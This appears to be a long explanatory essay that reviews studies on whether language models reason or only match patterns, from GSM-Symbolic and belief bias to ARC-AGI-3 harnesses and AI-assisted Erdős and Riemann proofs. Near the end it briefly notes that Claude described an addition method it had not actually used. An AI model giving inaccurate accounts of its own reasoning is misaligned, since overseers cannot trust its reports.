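The much larger drops in the last column of the table need a different explanation, and Długosz and colleagues didn't retest those questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar test of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones in the same style for the test.

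With these clauses, the drop in accuracy returned at almost the same size. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and accepted only 117 of 945. For example, it rejected a clause saying that a later review had found three of a basketball player's baskets to be worth two points instead of three, but accepted one about unpaid days off in a different month from the one in the question. On the 117 questions with accepted clauses, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

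The post concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But the version of GPT-4o it tested was already available when Mirzadeh and colleagues published their paper, and that version also did well on the accepted questions. This suggests that ambiguous wording caused much of the original drop, and that better models explain at most part of the difference. Some of Apple's published examples do have ambiguous wording. One asks how much more loaves cost than muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and the word "if" makes the donation sound relevant.

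The new result also has weaknesses. Language models wrote the clauses and judged which ones were fair. When Opus 4.6 was the judge, it kept 36% of them instead of 12%, although the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Throwing out most of the clauses may have left the ones that are easiest to ignore, and 117 questions are too few to reveal a small drop. Neither study tested schoolchildren, who might also have subtracted the small kiwis.

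### Larger puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, made puzzles harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers, and compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. Ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither solved any of the hardest. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that some of the puzzles were impossible to solve and that others required answers longer than the models could output. In the disk puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the shortest solution, so 15 disks need 32,767 moves. A model that knows the short recursive method may still be unable to write out every move. The objection is sound for those puzzles, but it doesn't show that the models would otherwise have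 succeeded. Later results on one kind of puzzle, Blocksworld, are more informative. In planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro solved most of a set of problems that went far beyond the usual five blocks.

### Rules for languages that don't exist

In September 2026, Zimmerman and colleagues published the first results of a study in which models get descriptions of invented languages but no examples. They wanted tasks in which following an instruction means writing text that looks improbable. They avoided tasks that depend on counting, so the objection about shuffled alphabets doesn't apply. To check that the models hadn't seen the tasks, they searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers, and found one, in unrelated contexts.

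The tests covered GPT-4o, Qwen with step-by-step "thinking" turned on, the same Qwen model with it turned off, OLMo, and Llama 3 70B without post-training. Each model answered 50 times per rule, and the rules came in three families.

**Stories.** Each model received a prompt listing letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". In one condition, the model had to write an ordinary English story anyway. In another, the prompt presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the model had to write a story in that language. If models only copied what was in the prompt, both conditions should give similar results. In GPT-4o's typical story, rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the first condition and 57% in the second. Qwen with thinking and OLMo showed the same contrast. Llama's stories hardly differed between the two conditions.

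In the double-verb task, models had to follow each verb with an irrelevant one ending in "-qw". A second version of the rule also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first. In ordinary text, verbs that appear close together tend to be related, but in every model the paired verbs became less similar in meaning under the second version. Models varied in how reliably they added the ending.

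The translation tasks had answer keys. In one, a model had to translate between two invented systems with swapped tense endings. The ending "-qw" marks the past in the first system and the future in the second, so copying it gives the wrong tense. The task combined about 15 such rules. A harder version had 17 and used mostly numbers and punctuation, and its prompt and correct answer had no characters in common.

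On the first translation task, all five models came closer to the answer key than random strings did, and some matched it exactly. On the harder version, Qwen with thinking had a median similarity to the key of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o was next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. The same Qwen network did much worse with thinking turned off, so most of its lead came from writing out intermediate steps.

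One clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong parrot hypothesis. Zimmerman and colleagues call this kind of argument an existence proof. An exact translation into a notation the model had never seen is a good candidate for such a counterexample, because surface patterns would favour other outputs and chance would almost never produce the right string.

The study is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how often models follow unfamiliar rules or whether they would do so in another task. Because the team judged only the output, we can't tell whether a model that failed misunderstood the rule or understood it but couldn't produce the text. The study compares models with random strings and with one another, so it doesn't show how well people would follow 17 rules at once. Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that the models reason or understand as people do.

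They claim to have refuted the strong parrot hypothesis even for models without post-training, but the evidence for those models is weaker. Llama chose less similar verbs when told to, and did better than random strings on the easier translation. But it showed no detectable success on the harder one, and its stories could have come from merely seeing the letter pairs. The exact translations came from post-trained models, so the refutation is much firmer for them.

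## Do models make the same mistakes as people?

If a child says that 17 + 25 is 32, her teacher can guess that she added the columns and forgot to carry the 1. Researchers also draw inferences about language models from their mistakes. They infer that a model which makes the same mistakes as people probably works in a similar way, and that a model which makes mistakes no person would make doesn't understand the task, even if it usually gets the answer right.

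Both inferences can fail. A model could answer 32 without adding any columns, either by copying children's mistakes from its training text or by combining a correct rule for the last digit with a bad estimate of the total. The programming language Python makes a strange mistake that nobody would make on paper, giving 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, but this comes from the way computers store fractions and doesn't show that Python can't add. People also rely on shallow cues, so a mistake caused by a shallow cue doesn't show that a model lacks something people have.

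### Whales that walk

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this valid example: "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." The conclusion is false only because the first premise is false. "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid. People often judge such arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

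In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues predicted that language models would share this bias because their training text reflects what people know and believe. They wrote new syllogisms to avoid any that the models might have seen. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, mostly called arguments with true conclusions valid and arguments with false conclusions invalid. In 2023 the team gave the same kinds of problems to people and to four more models. The larger models were better at recognizing valid arguments but also accepted several invalid ones.

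Models resembled people in more than their right and wrong answers. They were also more confident on syllogisms that people answered quickly, even after the team controlled for how believable the conclusion was and whether the answer was correct.

On another task, models and people made different mistakes. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you need to turn over the D and the 7, because a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule. Most people choose the D and the 3, the two cards the rule mentions. In the versions that Dasgupta and colleagues used, models made this mistake less often than people did, but they more often picked a card like the F, which can't break the rule. The comparison isn't firm, because scoring the models differently brought their mistakes closer to people's in some cases.

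Dasgupta and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the bias. Models may copy bad inferences that people have written down, or models and people may separately develop the same habit because it usually works. The second is plausible because a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion. Anyone who mostly meets true premises can therefore treat a false conclusion as a sign of a bad argument, and will go wrong only when a premise is false, as in the whale example. The models that replaced improbable messages with probable ones in the cipher experiments may have had a similar habit. The team proposes changing models' training data to find out which origin is right. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes the mechanisms behind the bias as still poorly understood.

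The bias is much weaker in some models than in others. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and measured

bias = accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict

Twelve of the models were biased. The average bias was 10.8 percentage points, but it was under 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for the weakest. The measure is rough, because half the syllogisms used made-up words such as "blargs" and the team grouped these with the unbelievable ones. A model that tended to reject arguments with made-up words would also look biased.

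Reasoning step by step doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to ignore plausibility and analyse each premise often still gave the plausible answer after writing what looked like logical reasoning. People also give reasons for answers they reached some other way.

### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. This is the best-known question from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer.

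In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave OpenAI's models 150 new questions of this type and 50 questions that contain a false assumption. One of the 50 asks which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid. The tempting answer is Antoni Gaudí, but the church is in Barcelona. If a model gave the tempting answer, they checked that it could state the relevant fact. They also gave the questions to 500 people and dropped 45 who admitted using a language model or other help.

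| | Reflection test: correct | Reflection test: tempting wrong answer | False assumptions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |

The earliest and smallest models mostly gave wrong answers that nobody would find tempting. As the models improved, they began to give the tempting wrong answers, and davinci-003 did so more often than people. These mistakes largely disappeared with ChatGPT. If human-like mistakes were a reliable sign of human-like thinking, OpenAI's models would have acquired it and then lost it within a generation. OpenAI made GPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further for chat, so the change probably came from that training and not from a bigger network.

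Part of the improvement came from writing out the steps, which GPT-3.5 did in 97% of its answers to the reflection test. But GPT-4 still got 88% right when asked for the shortest possible answer.

In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) investigated what caused the mistakes by rewording the bat-and-ball questions without the phrase "more than". With the new wording, davinci-003 got every one right. This suggests that the phrase had led it to subtract one number from the other, as people do, though the rewording also made the problem simpler.

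Correct answers can come from shortcuts too. Another question in the test describes lily pads that double in area every day and cover a lake in 48 days, and asks when they covered half of it. On questions like this, davinci-003 went from 12% to 92% correct after seeing seven solved examples. The answer is always the total minus one, here day 47, so a model could learn to subtract one without taking the doubling into account. ChatGPT may have seen many such puzzles in training, but that is less likely to explain its success on questions with false assumptions, which don't follow a single pattern.

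### The soup on the table

Logic puzzles are unusual, and people may think differently about everyday events. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, which Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison first posted in June 2026, tested this with 433 short problems. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The expected answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. Other problems gave the outcome and asked for the cause.

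The 142 participants were right 71% of the time. They did badly even on some problems that seem trivial. If a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, the painting is still north of him, but on problems like this people were right only 58% of the time, not much better than guessing. With distant cities instead of paintings, they were right 64% of the time.

Studdiford and Lupyan gave the same problems to 46 models. The closest match to people was Google's Gemma 4 12B. They sorted the problems by topic and by whether they asked for a cause or an outcome, which gave 22 groups, and the correlation between people's accuracy and the model's preference for the right answer was 0.89. Simple measures of how common or predictable the wording was didn't explain the match. (The methods section of the paper mentions only 25 models, so the text may mix two versions of the study.)

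They then looked for the source of the match inside Gemma. They made two kinds of small change to each problem, one that changes the right answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and one that doesn't, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. They sorted the model's attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers, by which kind of change affected them more. Switching off the heads that responded more to irrelevant content greatly reduced the match with people. Switching off those that responded more to the underlying relation reduced it less than switching off heads at random.

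From this they conclude that models resemble people because both match patterns. The evidence about the models is good, but they didn't examine the processes behind people's answers. The result also follows partly from the method. People's accuracy varied with irrelevant content, so removing the attention heads that make a model's answers vary with content should make the model less like them, regardless of how people reason.

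Some of the mistakes may be sensible readings of an ambiguous story. When told that Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. In an ordinary story, somebody who turns on a stove near some stew is about to heat it, whereas few people heat coffee that way. Readers who assume that the writer mentioned the stove for a reason will say that the stew gets warmer. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that the mistakes weren't careless, because people who retook the problems they had got wrong tended to repeat their answers and could justify them. But people with a sensible reading of an ambiguous story would do the same. Ambiguity doesn't explain wrong answers about the painting, which stays where it is on any reading.

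The strongest models did better than people and resembled them less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 61% for Gemma 4 12B. As with the syllogisms and the reflection test, human-like mistakes were more typical of middling models. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that the strongest models have learned to apply patterns better suited to each task, but they didn't examine those models' internals.

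### A model trained to choose as people do

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur, a language model meant to behave like people. They trained an existing model on the choices people made in many psychology experiments, so that it predicts what a participant will do next. The preprint's title calls Centaur a foundation model of human cognition, and *Nature* published the work in 2025.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) disputes that description, arguing that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition because it proposes no mechanisms that could produce people's choices. Centaur could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that have nothing to do with people. If so, a good fit is little evidence that it works as people do.

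The criticism of the claim about cognition is sound. The network trained on simulated solar systems also predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but its estimates of the forces bore no resemblance to Newton's law. Shared mistakes are even weaker evidence of a human-like process in Centaur than in Gemma, because Centaur's training rewarded it for reproducing people's mistakes. Accurate predictions about kinds of experiment absent from its training would be more impressive, but a different process could still produce them.

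Centaur's predictions are still useful. If Centaur predicts people's choices much better than a psychological theory does, the theory has missed some regularity in those choices. Researchers can then look for that regularity, and they can examine Centaur's internal activity far more easily than a person's.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give the most careful defence of the second inference, from alien mistakes to a lack of understanding, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They begin by explaining why exams work for people. Nobody can test a student on every possible haiku, but people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake.

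The team calls a set of questions that reveals every human misunderstanding a keystone. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, which sorts examples into correct and incorrect ones, and let f* be the right interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

and no smaller set would do. The implication holds only for human interpretations. A model might misunderstand haiku in some way that no person does, and then it could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

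The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often each model failed to apply the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
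| Produce an example | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

In the first row, the team doubled the error rate so that guessing, which would get half of those questions right, scores 1. A rate of 0.55 there means the models got about 27.5% of the answers wrong. The other two rows show plain error rates.

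In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the words didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme and recognize the mistake would be very unlikely to make it.

One objection is that giving a correct definition is too easy a test of understanding, since we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before giving her credit for understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required correct answers to some of the classification questions, and report that this helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A student who was right 95% of the time would miss at least one of the ten about 40% of the time.

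A more serious objection is that people might fail these tasks too. The paper responds with examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, but gives no human scores. Some of the examples, such as the rhyme, are convincing. Other tasks are harder to judge. For the psychological concepts, models had to say whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a given bias, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree with the experts about some of the posts. People can also define an even number and still call 798 odd. Potemkins are by definition mistakes that people wouldn't make, so the rates in the table are hard to interpret without human scores on the same questions.

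People can also have the opposite problem. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) points out that his five-year-old uses language very well but can't explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. He argues, in defence of language models, that use is what counts. By the same standard, though, a correct definition counts for little if the model can't write the rhyme.

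Mancoridis and colleagues also had models check their own work. In one test, a model produced an example or non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 0.03. In another test, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had got right, answered them and graded the answers. On this test, o3-mini scored 0.66 and GPT-4o scored 0.46. The two tests rank the models in opposite order, so neither can be a simple measure of how coherent a model's concepts are. The team calls the second score a lower bound on potemkins, because it misses mistakes that the model fails to notice when grading. That is true only if every slip reveals a misunderstanding, an assumption that ignores the difference between competence and performance.

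All seven models in the main test came out by early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models. Reasoning didn't clearly help in this test. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, was the best at recognizing examples and tied for the worst at editing them. The team has published its questions and labels, so others can repeat the test on newer models and on people.

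## Which tests could settle the question?

A test can favour one view over another only if the two views predict different results. Suppose a sceptic thinks that a model adapts stored solutions, and an optimist thinks that it has general methods. A test result multiplies the odds in the optimist's favour by

P(result if the model has general methods) / P(result if it adapts stored solutions)

If the optimist gave the model a 95% chance of passing a test and the sceptic gave it 80%, a pass multiplies the odds that the optimist is right by only about 1.2. If the sceptic had said 10%, a pass would multiply them by 9.5. Both have to state their predictions before the test, since anyone can claim afterwards to have expected the result.

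A decisive test also needs questions whose answers can't be in the training data, and scores from people who took the same test under similar conditions. The testers must control the scaffolding, meaning the software, tools and human help around the model. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also want a list of questions fixed in advance, so that failures are counted, and the same budget for every model. Few of the tests described so far meet all these conditions. For example, the base-9 study had no human scores, and the taxi tests compared networks with a perfect map.

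### Games without instructions

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be new to everyone who tries them. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a study that collected over 1,700 attempts from 316 people on 400 of the original puzzles.

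The third version consists of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In March, the paper called this version the only general test of this kind that AI systems had not yet saturated.

Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on games that ARC Prize does not publish. Both scores are for the same model, but each used a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

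| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the Standard harness. With the same harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

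Which score is better evidence depends on what we want to know. People remember what they did ten moves ago, so the Provider Adapter harness is arguably closer to the conditions they played under. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with the Standard harness, and it now reports both scores.

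The human comparison is fairly good. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Leaving out people who didn't finish probably makes the baseline harder to beat. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra's notes are also informative because they record the kind of state that researchers had to look for with probes in Othello-GPT. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Astra devised this notation during the game.

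A sceptic can reply that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and that OpenAI had months to train on similar ones. If so, Astra may have learned a general method for playing small puzzle games. That would still be more than Chollet's account allows if the games need new kinds of program, but nobody has shown that they do. ARC Prize says it had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from AI, and it now accepts that Astra clears the test's bar. Chollet reviewed the post before it came out. ARC Prize isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

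If Astra had failed, optimists would have blamed the harness. The gap between its two scores suggests that they would have had a point.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but a list of open problems may be out of date. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about.

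Bloom and Epoch AI have since built a more careful test. Bloom chose the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026, and they wrote these as 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture, working alone, with one attempt, $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the conjectures (3%), and the other four systems tested solved none.

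The low Erdős scores are weak evidence against the models, because mathematicians had failed on these problems too. Suppose an optimist gives a model a 5% chance of solving a famous open problem and a sceptic gives it 0.1%. A solution multiplies the odds in the optimist's favour by 50, while a failure multiplies them by 0.95, which hardly changes them. The scores may also understate mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. ARC-AGI works the other way round. People can solve every game, so failure would count heavily against a model.

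By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from 722 manuscripts on 372 problems that OpenAI published on 6 October, written by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and used one fixed procedure for most of them, with about three hours of computing per result. The success rate is therefore roughly known. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of those it posed. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

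Outsiders have checked some of this work:

- **Errors.** OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.
- **Lean proofs.** About 42% of the main results have one. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the ones without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).
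- **The zeta function.** One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. It has a Lean proof, which somebody outside OpenAI has replicated.
- **The Hodge conjecture.** In late November, a proof of a special case was still unchecked. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report, quotes a number theorist who doubts that anyone understands it, though it has simplified his own work.

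In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis is that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the standard one, that dozens of people could compile the code, that the code proves that statement and no other, and that several independent proof checkers accept it.

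No model can have retrieved this proof, but nobody controlled how much a human helped. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and replaced a step that doesn't work for whole numbers with a chain of transformations. He says Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and that he isn't yet an expert in those parts of the argument. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but he credits Claude with work he could have claimed as his own.

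A sceptic who accepts the proofs can still say that the models recombined known methods. For instance, the zeta manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known technique, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Mathematicians recombine known methods too, so the sceptic would have to say in advance which kinds of recombination a pattern matcher can't do.

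Lean also can't show that a model understands its own argument. OpenAI's September solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, came with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team found that the paper and the Lean proof don't correspond. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Similarly, when Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it described a method it hadn't used.

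A project called First Proof avoids some of these problems. Mathematicians contribute questions they have solved in their own research but never published, so people are known to be able to answer them. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty referees graded the proofs without knowing who had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade.

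### Models that stop at a past date

Another way to keep the answer out of the training data is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and then ask it to make the discovery. The Erdős conjectures already allow a version of this test with a short gap between the training cutoff and the discovery. The latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch had evaluated was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68, so testers can ask a model with a published cutoff about a conjecture they now know to be provable.

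The more ambitious version would train a model on nothing written after 1904, then ask it why experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Einstein answered in 1905 with special relativity. But Hendrik Lorentz had published the theory's central equations in 1904, so the model could repeat them without having Einstein's idea. Moving the cutoff back to 1886 would exclude Lorentz's equations, but it would also exclude the most important evidence, the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887.

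Later knowledge can also leak in through modern introductions to old books, wrongly dated scans, or recently written post-training examples. The person asking the question knows the answer and may hint at it. A better test would give the model many later findings, mixed with rival theories that scientists of the time took equally seriously, and ask which are true.

No published work seems to report a major discovery by a model trained this way. A failure would be hard to interpret, because there is far less old text to learn from and almost every physicist of 1904 missed relativity too. A success would be strong evidence that the model wasn't just retrieving the idea, though a sceptic could point to precursors in the training text.

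### Training again without the examples

If researchers control the training text, they can remove the examples that a model might be copying and retrain the model without them. Small-scale tests of this kind have given opposite results. When a square block of neighbouring sums was left out of training, GPT-2 did much worse on the sums in that block. Othello-GPT still made legal moves after training on games that excluded one of the four possible openings.

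For a large language model, the experiment needs three training runs: one on all the text, one with the relevant documents removed, and one with the same number of random documents removed. The third run shows how much accuracy falls just from having less text. If the model has a general method for addition in any base, removing every sum in base 9 should lower its accuracy on such sums only about as much as removing random documents does, provided the question explains base 9.

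The hard part is finding all the relevant documents. A filter that catches 99% of 100,000 documents leaves 1,000, and paraphrases get past simple filters. Researchers also have to filter the post-training data, or the model may learn from it what they removed from pretraining. If the model still succeeds, a sceptic can say that it adapted sums in base 8. If researchers remove those too, the sceptic can say the same about base 7, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on which examples count as neighbours. Chang and colleagues' "coverage" defines these exactly for invented operations, where they could list every question that swapping fragments can reach.

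This design comes closest to testing what causes a model's success, but it would be expensive. The OLMo models are natural candidates because their training text is public, but no one seems to have published an experiment of this kind on a model near the frontier.

### Predicting failures from the inside

Researchers who know how a model does a task should be able to predict which new questions it will get wrong. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of 92 with the sum's last digit, 5. If the estimate slipped to 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of 95.

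A child who forgets to carry also answers 85 when the correct sum is 95. The sum 31 + 64 can distinguish column addition from adding with partial rules, because it has no carry to forget. If Claude adds with partial rules, a poor estimate could still lead it to answer 85 instead of 95. It should then sometimes be off by exactly ten even when there is nothing to carry, and researchers could read its estimate from the network to predict which sums it will get wrong.

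Beckmann and colleagues came close to such a test when they removed most of the taxi network's illegal turns by strengthening its signal for the taxi's position. This result confirms their explanation of mistakes they had already seen. A stricter test would be to predict which routes the network will get wrong.

Such predictions should also be more accurate than those of someone who has seen only the model's past answers. Anyone can guess that longer sums and longer routes will cause more errors, without knowing anything about the mechanism. The method has so far worked on small networks and selected cases. Failed predictions are also useful, because they show that the description of the mechanism was wrong or incomplete.

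### Disputes that turn on the definition

No score on these tests would answer Bender's objection about communicative intent or Cheryl Chen's about being embedded in the world. Experiments can show whether a model has a body or tracks a reader's beliefs, but not whether understanding requires these things.

*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands the proof. If right answers are enough for understanding, Claude understood at least the steps it contributed, but if understanding requires a short description from which the rest follows, the proof's 17 million lines of code are no evidence of it. Researchers could ask Claude for a shorter explanation and judge its quality, but they would still have to decide whether the proof alone had shown any understanding.

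Claims about how models work, and where they will fail, can be tested. These are the results that the two views should lead us to expect:

| Test | If the model adapts stored solutions | If it has general methods | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New games | Low scores on games that need a new kind of program | Scores close to people's | Astra matched people with one harness and scored 62.7% with the other |
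| Open problems | Solutions only where a small change to a known proof is enough | Some solutions that need new ideas | Many solutions, some verified, but experts are still judging how new the ideas are |
| Training up to a past date | No better than chance at choosing later findings over equally respectable rivals | Better than chance | No convincing result |
| Removed examples | A much bigger drop than after removing random text | About the same drop | A big drop for GPT-2's sums, almost none for Othello openings |
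| Failures predicted from mechanisms | Errors where a partial rule or stored example doesn't reach, such as a sum off by ten with no carry | Errors only where a step of the general method goes wrong, such as a lost carry | Good explanations of known errors in small networks, few advance predictions |

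## Why does the answer matter for AI safety and forecasting?

A claim about AI depends on this dispute if it would change were the other side right. If a program written by a language model breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital has the same problem whether the model understood computers or recombined old code. But the dispute matters a good deal when someone predicts that the same model could break into a system unlike any in its training text. Arguments about AI safety often mix claims that depend on the dispute with claims that don't, so a critic can refute one kind without refuting the other.

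### Reading a rising curve

Suppose the best score on a programming benchmark rises from 20% to 80% in two years. Someone who thinks that models learn general methods will conclude that models have become better at programming, and will expect similar gains on other programming tasks. Someone who thinks that models adapt stored solutions will conclude that newer models were trained on more problems like those in the benchmark, so most of its questions now closely resemble a training example. (In the extreme case, called contamination, the question itself was in the training data.) On this view, the gains should shrink as tasks get less like the training examples.

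Scores could keep rising whether models understand or only match patterns. With enough similar examples, a model that only adapts stored solutions could reach 100%, so a sceptic who expects scores to stall needs another reason, such as a shortage of examples.

Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on them. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

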